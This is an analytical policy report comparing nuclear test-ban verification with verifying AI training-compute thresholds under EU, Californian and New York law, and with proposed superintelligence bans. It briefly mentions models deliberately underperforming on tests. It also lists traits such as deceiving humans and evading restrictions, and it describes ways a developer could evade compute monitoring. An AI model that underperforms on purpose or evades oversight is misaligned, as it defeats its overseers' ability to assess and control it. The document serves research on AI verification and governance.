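The 1960 definition would have removed a major source of dispute under the later treaty. An estimate of yield from seismic readings can be wrong, so two governments can agree on every reading and still disagree about the yield. Magnitude, as defined in 1960, was the result of an agreed procedure, so nobody would have needed the secret American formula or a bias correction to decide whether an event was over the limit.

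The difference between test sites would still have mattered, because it would have made the rule unequal. With the constants that seismologists published later, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk and 10.6 kt in Nevada. These yields are approximate because the 1960 magnitude scale differed slightly from the later one, but the United States could have tested devices about four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could. Once Soviet scientists understood this, they would have had good reason to demand a different limit for each site, and the two countries would have argued about bias when negotiating the treaty instead of when judging compliance.

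A single magnitude limit set near 150 kt would likewise have been generous to one country or strict with the other.

Random variation would also have remained. Kistiakowsky's paper estimated that identical explosions in the same conditions could differ by 0.1 to 0.2 magnitude units, so a tester who wanted to stay within the limit would have to leave a margin. The paper suggested working up through smaller explosions, which would let a tester confidently reach at least half the permitted yield. It is sensible to make the tester responsible for the margin, because a weapon's designers know more about its likely yield than foreign monitors do. But a tester who left too small a margin could still exceed the limit by accident.

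The two sides would also have needed to agree on the instruments. Soviet and American scientists had reported substantially different magnitudes for the same American tests. The draft therefore specified what kind of seismograph each station should use and how analysts should read the recordings. These rules could remove disagreements about method, but a government could still challenge a particular station's accuracy.

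Muffling was a more basic problem. The Defense Department objected that the proposal set no maximum yield and only required testers to keep the instrument readings down. A magnitude limit therefore permits muffling instead of treating it as cheating, which is acceptable only if the tests a state can muffle do not matter much.

Monitors would still have had to tell explosions from earthquakes. Kistiakowsky's paper estimated that the Soviet Union had about 105 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. A full international network would leave about 25 of them unidentified, and a network with stations only in the United States and the Soviet Union would leave 70. This difficulty came from the low limit rather than the use of magnitude, since an explosion of 150 kt is easy to identify. The 1960 plan therefore still needed inspections, averaging about 20 a year in the version the United States presented.

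The choice of number was also partly political. American scientists estimated that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to 19 kt in the rock of a 1957 Nevada test called Rainier. The Defense Department preferred 5.00, which would have allowed 43 kt, and said openly that the limit should leave room for some weapons development. Kistiakowsky's paper called 4.75 the best compromise, because a higher limit would legalise tests that monitors could control, while a lower one would require too many inspections and give testers more reason to use cavities.

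The Soviet Union accepted the general approach in 1960 but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Eisenhower agreed to one, provided the two sides first signed a treaty and agreed on the number of inspections. Herter had opposed the idea in January because the Soviet Union could test below the limit, confident that the signals would be too weak to justify an inspection. By March, *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (1960) included inspections both above and below the limit.

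While the moratorium lasted, the proposal would have worked much like a total ban. Monitors would have checked for larger tests, and compliance below magnitude 4.75 would have rested more on trust and intelligence. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the planned summit collapsed. Kennedy revived the proposal in April 1961, but the negotiations were deadlocked when the Soviet Union resumed testing that September.

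### Who decides what is adequate?

Even a clear rule leaves governments to decide how much evidence they need. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) argues that this decision is itself political. She identifies two sources of difficulty. The first is that states have to judge each other's behaviour without a strong authority above them, and checking on a rival creates opportunities for spying. The second is that people in and around government use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want.

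In Gallagher's account, negotiators agree on verification when the most important governments and domestic groups want a treaty and think workable checks will not cost too much. Opponents can prevent agreement by making the problem harder. Her history ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive ban was not an American priority even if monitors could verify it satisfactorily, an objection that better seismology could not have met.

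A government's demand for strict checks does not by itself reveal its motive. Gallagher (2002), in *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, notes that a state may want intrusive inspections because it needs confidence in compliance or because it hopes to block the negotiations. A state that wants weak checks may care more about getting an agreement, or about protecting its own secrets, than about catching violations.

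Scientists who studied much the same seismic evidence reached opposite conclusions about whether a comprehensive ban could be verified. The Livermore paper *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out every very small explosion. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued that seismic networks could monitor such a ban even if a tester took extreme measures to avoid detection. Sykes and Evernden were concerned with explosions down to about a kiloton, whereas the Livermore paper required certainty at any yield.

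Another Livermore paper, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, comes close to Gallagher's position. It concludes that even extensive networks inside a country could not identify every explosion, and that each nation would have to make a political and military judgement about the risk. Keeny made such a judgement in 1960, arguing that inspectors did not need to check every suspicious event because a state would need a series of illegal tests to create a real threat, and it could not be sure what American intelligence would discover.

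The main reply to Gallagher is that measurements limit which judgements are reasonable. Daley, who draws on her work, points out that instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources, and analysts can measure false-alarm rates. Governments can disagree about whether a 1 in 5 chance of missing a violation is acceptable, but better data can show that the chance is 1 in 60. After calibration, it was much harder to argue that the Soviet Union had been testing at 400 kt. But no current measurement can support a promise that monitors will detect a 10 kg nuclear experiment.

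The Soviet dispute fits both Gallagher's argument and the reply to it. American officials had political reasons to demand more certainty, and new measurements eventually narrowed what they could plausibly claim. The two effects are hard to separate because US-Soviet relations were improving at the same time.

The timing of measurements also matters. The physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on the ratification of the threshold treaty, concluded that presenting technical questions early makes them much less political in the final debate. Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but American scientists did not measure a Soviet weapons test on site until 1988.

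## Does a limit on training compute behave like a limit on yield?

A limit on training compute behaves only partly like a limit on yield. An estimate of training compute can be about as accurate as a good estimate of yield, and both can leave doubt about whether a case near the limit exceeded it. But a 150 kt limit allowed the same explosive power in 1990 as in 1974, whereas a fixed compute limit allows stronger models over time because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. A training run also produces no waves that another country can record from thousands of kilometres away.

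### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, sets out the duties that follow. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

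These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can now demand information, test a model, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or have the model withdrawn. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some other rules, but National Law Review notes that the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

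California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers who train a model above that threshold to publish a report when they release it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

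The governor of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it now covers the same models as California's law. An earlier version covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

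None of these laws limits how large a model a developer may train, although some treaty proposals would. A 160 kt test would have broken the 1974 limit, but a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is legal in Europe if the developer meets the duties that follow. Uncertainty near the limit therefore does less harm for compute than it did for yield. A developer who is unsure whether a model will pass the threshold can notify the Commission anyway, while a weapons laboratory that was unsure of a device's yield had to test a smaller one or risk a violation.

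### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) accept either method. For the most common type of large language model, the model-based formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

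Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25. The simple formula is only about 6 percent too low.

The hardware-based formula needs no information about the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and the results of earlier calculations.

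Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 percent utilisation, the run uses 10^4 × 2.59 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. The table shows the result for utilisation from 20 to 60 percent, the range Erben and colleagues consider typical.

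| Utilisation | Training compute | Position relative to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Just above |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10^25 | Above |
| 60% | 1.56 × 10^25 | Above |

A monitor who assumes 40 percent utilisation will overestimate the compute by a factor of 1.33 if the true figure is 30 percent, and underestimate it by a factor of 1.25 if the true figure is 50 percent. These errors are close to the factor of 1.3 that seismologists could reach at a calibrated test site. If the monitor knows only that utilisation is between 20 and 60 percent, the same assumption could give an estimate that is too high by a factor of two, which is similar to the uncertainty at an uncalibrated site. The comparison is loose, because the seismic figures cover 95 percent of measurements, while the utilisation figures are just a plausible range.

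A wrong assumption about the chips, like a wrong bias correction for Kazakhstan, can cause a systematic error. Chips can usually perform twice as many operations per second if each number takes up half as many bits. The Commission counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers are. A monitor who assumes 16-bit numbers when the developer uses 8-bit ones will therefore underestimate the compute of every run at that site by about half.

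For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the hardware-based and model-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which gives a rough idea of the error in practice. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a false report. That standard is lenient if honest estimates seldom differ by more than a factor of two, and a developer could understate its compute several times over without reaching it.

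The Commission asks developers for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But a developer can measure its own compute much more easily than foreign seismologists could measure a yield, because it knows its chips, software and model, while they had to infer the yield without knowing the device or the rock.

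### Deciding what counts as training

Differences in how training compute is defined can cause far larger discrepancies than errors in measuring it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10^11. A count that leaves out the compute used to generate the games would therefore be more than 500 times too low. Erben and colleagues would include this compute, and note that developers have begun to train language models in similar ways.

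The Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude failed experiments, safety tests and the generation of publicly available data. They also exclude the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The smaller model can therefore gain abilities from training that is not included in its total.

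Experts disagree on some of these choices. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, then combines them into one. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all ten models, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest model, which gives 10^25, though they admit that a developer could exploit this rule. The two totals differ tenfold, and the loose definition of the kiloton could hardly have changed a yield by that much.

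### How a fixed limit drifts

Yield measures the force of an explosion, but training compute measures what a developer puts into a model rather than what the model can do. In this respect, a compute limit is more like the limit on seismic magnitude that Eisenhower proposed in 1960. A tester could have stayed within that limit with a larger explosion by muffling the seismic waves. Similarly, a developer with better algorithms or data can train a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit. But muffling was difficult and expensive, whereas developers improve their algorithms anyway to save money.

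The speed of this progress is hard to measure because, according to Erben and colleagues, experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The table therefore uses three assumed rates to show how much a fixed limit would drift in two years. The last column applies the same drift to the 150 kt limit.

| Assumed yearly fall in compute needed for the same ability | What a 10^25 FLOP run can match after two years | Equivalent drift of a 150 kt limit |
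|---|---|---|
| 2 times | An older run of 4 × 10^25 | 600 kt |
| 3 times | An older run of 9 × 10^25 | 1,350 kt |
| 5 times | An older run of 2.5 × 10^26 | 3,750 kt |

Even at the slowest of these rates, two years of progress would change the effective limit by more than the factor-of-two uncertainty over the yields of Soviet tests. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to keep catching models of the same ability.

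A regulator that wanted to catch only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold instead. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a limit of 10^25 would have to rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. The two goals would then require limits more than 100 times apart. The threshold treaty did not have this problem, because its limit kept the same meaning without being changed.

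Erben and colleagues favour the second goal and recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

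Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, sometimes with very little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a stage in which researchers taught a 405-billion-parameter model to prefer useful answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute already used, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but such methods can improve particular skills much more. Other developers use more compute at this stage. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, largely to improve its reasoning.

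A model can also perform better with more compute during use, for example by trying several solutions and choosing the best. That compute does not count towards the training total. By contrast, the yield of a nuclear test is fixed once the explosion is over.

### What a monitor could observe

A monitor checking a compute limit has to identify training as well as measure how much compute it uses, because the same data centre can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, and these can look alike from outside. Verifying a compute threshold therefore combines the measurement problem of the 1974 treaty with an identification problem like that of the comprehensive ban.

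Large-scale training depends on equipment that is hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that the most advanced AI requires big data centres and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

| Method | What a monitor would learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity data and records of chip sales | Where large data centres are and roughly how much computing they can do | Available now |
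| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | The records exist, but the EU's legal right to them is unclear |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should be | Could begin at once if governments allowed it |
| Tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors | How hard the chips are working and how much data they exchange | Proposed as an addition to existing hardware |
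| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the developer's records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Hardware attestation, in which secure electronics certify what a chip has done | Whether the chip did the work its owner declared | Experts disagree on whether it could work between rival states |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think a hardware attestation system could be in large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most of the methods they studied would need years of research. They also thought that physical access could often substitute for missing technology, so governments could start sooner if they tolerated more intrusion.

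A monitor with access to a data centre's records would not have to identify every job. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator declares what the chips have done and the monitor checks a sample. The operator then shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

Ruling out a prohibited run is harder at a larger data centre. In the example above, a run of 10^25 FLOP occupied 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 8 percent of a year. To rule out such a run, a monitor would have to account for about 92 percent of those chips' time. A centre with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in three days, so the monitor would have to account for more than 99 percent. If the limit were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the figure for the larger centre would fall back to about 92 percent.

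A developer can also divide a training run among several sites and combine the results into a single model. A state gained nothing by replacing one 300 kt test with two of 150 kt, because it wanted to know whether the whole device worked. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to hide a large run would spread it out, so monitors might have to watch fairly small data centres. They think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

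In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Uppsala University arms control researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a system based partly on the International Monitoring System. It would rely mainly on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection. Under the comprehensive test ban, a government must request an inspection, which the researchers think governments are reluctant to do when the suspect has powerful allies. An automatic trigger would avoid that problem, but only if ordinary commercial activity did not set it off too often.

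### What would play the part of calibration?

A calibration explosion let seismologists match the waves from a site to a known yield. The closest equivalent for AI would be a training run whose size the monitor already knew. The monitor could calculate the compute from the number of parameters and tokens, then record how many chips the run used, for how long and with how much electricity. This would show the site's normal utilisation, so later estimates would not depend on a guess of anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

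A developer could cheat by running the calibration job inefficiently, much as a state could have understated the yield of a calibration explosion. If the monitor recorded 30 percent utilisation and the developer later achieved 50 percent, the monitor would estimate a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at only 7.8 × 10^24. Monitors could guard against this by choosing the job themselves or repeating it on chips they trusted.

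Calibration would also go out of date. The rock under a test site stays the same, but developers replace the chips in a data centre and rewrite their software, and monitors would have to recalibrate each time.

Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores, using the relationship between compute and performance in known models. Regulators would investigate any model that scored unusually well for its declared compute. This check needs no access to the data centre, but regulators could repeat the American mistake of applying a Nevada formula to Kazakhstan. A formula based on last year's models would make an honest developer with better algorithms appear to have used more compute than it declared.

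### Secrecy and the demand for access

In the essay on verification quoted earlier, Daley examines a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on specified chips, and would let the other monitor it. Only undeclared or unmonitored runs above that amount would be forbidden. AI laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if they did not match.

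The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing without slowing either down. Daley thinks both might want this if they expected the competition to continue and neither believed a short lead would last. If one country thought a lead could bring a lasting monopoly, it would have little reason to warn its rival. He assumes the first case, which favours an agreement, without trying to prove it.

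Even then, monitoring could reveal too much. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access inspectors need to check whether a state is complying can also expose its weaknesses. A monitor who checks the size of a training run may learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which data centres do military work and how a leading company trains its models. Governments could also store the data and use better AI to learn more from it later.

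Daley's main claim is that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make matters worse, because the tools that find a forbidden training run can also uncover legitimate secrets.

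The dispute over Soviet tests followed part of this pattern, as American officials came to demand greater accuracy and more access. The process ended in 1988, when both governments accepted measurements at their own test sites. Daley's cycle is therefore a risk that political leaders can overcome when they want an agreement, though here it took 14 years.

Baker is more optimistic about secrecy. He notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Disclosing the location of a data centre seems no more sensitive. He argues that governments could accept inspections of AI chips if engineers found ways to check the chips without exposing the data on them. He also recommends starting with a limited system, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems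 all grew out of weaker ones.

Daley wants the same kind of technology, but doubts that anyone has shown it would work against a hostile government. Monitoring equipment would have to answer only a narrow question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, and let the inspected country confirm that it revealed nothing else. He also proposes that experts from both sides test claims about cheating under conditions agreed in advance, so that opponents could not keep inventing new objections. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the comprehensive test ban later used, though AI changes too fast for governments to take that long again.

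### A threshold as an early warning

Some of these weaknesses matter less if a threshold is meant to draw attention to a model rather than to limit what it can do. Daley defends training compute on those grounds. A large run needs chips, electricity and planning, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished, whereas seismologists could measure a nuclear test only after it had happened.

Erben and colleagues make a similar case. A developer can estimate compute before training, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and developers can deliberately make it perform badly on tests. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies. Erben and colleagues accept the criticism that smaller models increasingly match larger ones, but answer that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whatever its size. The Commission can do this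 only if it finds out about the model by some means other than the threshold.

The warning also has to arrive in time. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main run that it will pass the threshold. Once the run starts, how soon it passes the threshold depends on the hardware. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in a month, so a monitor who received monthly reports might learn of a run only after it had ended. Daley points out that by then the developer may already have copied the model.

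From January 2027, California's law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which includes the threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

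## Would an outright prohibition give AI a clearer line?

An outright prohibition would give AI a clearer line only if it covered something that inspectors could find and recognise. Most proposed prohibitions do not meet this condition. Bans on superintelligence, or on AI that builds better AI, require someone to judge what a system can do. A ban on large training runs needs a number to define "large", which makes it a threshold. The clearest rule in any of the proposals would forbid keeping large groups of AI chips outside monitored buildings.

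### What zero could mean

The United States interprets "zero" under the comprehensive test ban to mean no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. AI has no equivalent physical event, so supporters of a prohibition have to decide what to ban, and there are three main candidates.

| Candidate rule | What an inspector would have to show | Legal activity that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligent system | The system outperforms people at most or all mental tasks | Using a very capable system that is still weak in some areas |
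| No AI that builds better AI | The system does the work of improving AI, or greatly speeds it up | Programmers using the same system to write other software |
| No training above a low limit | A training run used more operations than the limit | Smaller training runs, or answering users' questions on the same chips |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence in the usual way, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of such systems.

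Inspectors would probably recognise a system that good easily, much as they would a 10 kt explosion, but only after someone had built it. A test ban can survive a violation, because the tester has gained one experiment and other governments can still respond. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system could permanently disempower humanity, which would leave nobody able to respond. People who share that fear want to prohibit something earlier in development, where the line is harder to draw.

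### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could plan and carry out an attack that would destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader and included systems that only matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify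 to do so.

The word "most" turns the first definition into a threshold. Suppose a system could outperform people on 55 percent of a long agreed list of tasks, and inspectors tested it on 100 of them chosen at random. It would still win on 50 or fewer about 18 percent of the time, and so pass as legal. A 200 kt nuclear test at an uncalibrated site had a similar chance, 21 percent, of passing as legal.

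Adding tasks would reduce this random error but would not settle which tasks belong on the list. A list full of mathematics and programming could give a different result from one full of teaching and management. The inspectors would also have to decide whether to compare the system with ordinary people or leading experts. The second definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. Inspectors would have to infer that from its performance on smaller tasks.

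The bill also bans systems that show early signs of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the text lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for use inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

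Reason objects that these traits would make existing AI illegal. It quotes the sponsors' press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is right, the leading American developers would be breaking the law as soon as the bill took effect. Both test bans, by contrast, restricted only new explosions and left existing weapons alone.

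The precursor rule also requires judgement. People could argue about whether a system "greatly" accelerates research, and almost any capable system can deceive someone in some circumstances. This vagueness is more serious because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases and, as Reason notes, cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The threshold test ban, with its "whoops" clause, treated accidents much more leniently.

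Supporters think waiting for proof of danger would be worse. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said no other industry relies on voluntary promises based on companies' own tolerance for risk. He also said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

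Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. To someone who believes that, stopping a dangerous system is worth outlawing some harmless ones.

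The bill also contains an explicit numerical rule. Stan, citing the sponsors' summary, reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

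The European Union uses the same number, but developers who cross it take on legal duties rather than having to stop. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used almost four times that much training compute, while DeepSeek's R1 is under the threshold at about 4 × 10^24. The European Commission accepts a 30 percent error in developers' estimates, which would matter much more if the law banned training above the threshold.

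### AI that builds better AI

In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower ban, posting "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

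One way to fill the gap would be to adapt the American definition of a nuclear explosion, a supercritical chain reaction that grows with each generation. A law could forbid a process in which each AI system, without people doing the work, speeds up the development of the next one by more than its predecessor did.

Radiation detectors beside a nuclear experiment can show whether a reaction became supercritical, but AI research has no such instrument. In early November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. That is strong evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. It does not show whether the process would keep accelerating without human researchers, which is what the imagined ban would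 forbid.

A ban on all use of AI in AI research would be easier to apply, because an inspector would not have to measure how much AI had sped up the research. But a programmer who asked a chatbot to find an error in training software would be breaking the law, while a programmer at a bank could legally ask the same chatbot the same question. The inspector would therefore have to establish what the software was for.

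A rule could also forbid an AI system from starting a training run without human approval. Inspectors could check a company's records for that approval, but they could not easily tell whether the person who gave it had understood the run or had simply accepted everything the system proposed.

### The draft treaty and its tiers

A ban on training avoids the need to judge what an AI system can do. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The draft treaty published with the book divides AI training into tiers.

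| Training | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| A run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| A run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The government reports it in advance and hands over the training code; an international agency can monitor it and order a pause |
| A run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model (post-training) above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

In the middle tier, the agency has 30 days to respond to a report, and it can extend that period. If it doesn't respond in time, that counts as approval. Scher and colleagues propose the same limits for whole training runs, under an agreement led by the United States and China.

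This prohibition is a threshold ban with a low limit. The nuclear powers also wanted to keep small tests legal under a treaty they called comprehensive, but they discussed this in private in 1994, whereas the limit is explicit in the AI proposal. That limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. It is also lower than the compute used for some well-known models, including R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

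Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A low limit also makes measurement errors less important, because it leaves a margin below the dangerous level. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the treaty without threatening anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment gave negotiators similar advice about nuclear tests.

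The draft treaty weakens its line by allowing exceptions. Two thirds of its Executive Council could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would then have to judge what a model was for. Peaceful nuclear explosions raised the same difficulty in the 1970s, and negotiators dealt with it by applying the 150 kt limit to those explosions too.

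The limits would also have little effect unless inspectors added up the compute from successive runs on the same model. The training that taught Llama 3.1 405B to prefer useful answers took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, so a developer would not have to report it and could repeat training of that size many times.

### How long the margin would last

A low limit delays the problem of drift but does not solve it. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The table shows how long a limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay below each of three assumed danger points. The last column adds one sudden advance as large as the transformer.

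| Compute that would be dangerous with today's methods | Margin above the limit | Time until the margin is gone | Time with one sudden advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 times | 2.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 4.5 years |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so even a thousandfold margin would be too small at this rate.

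Governments could keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. The draft treaty allows this, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower a compute limit in the same way. But if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^19 after ten years. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that much computation in 12 hours. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

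They therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the ban slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last about 25 years instead of four. In the long run, the training limit's success would depend mainly on the research ban.

A research ban sets no numerical limit and is much harder to check than a limit on training. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

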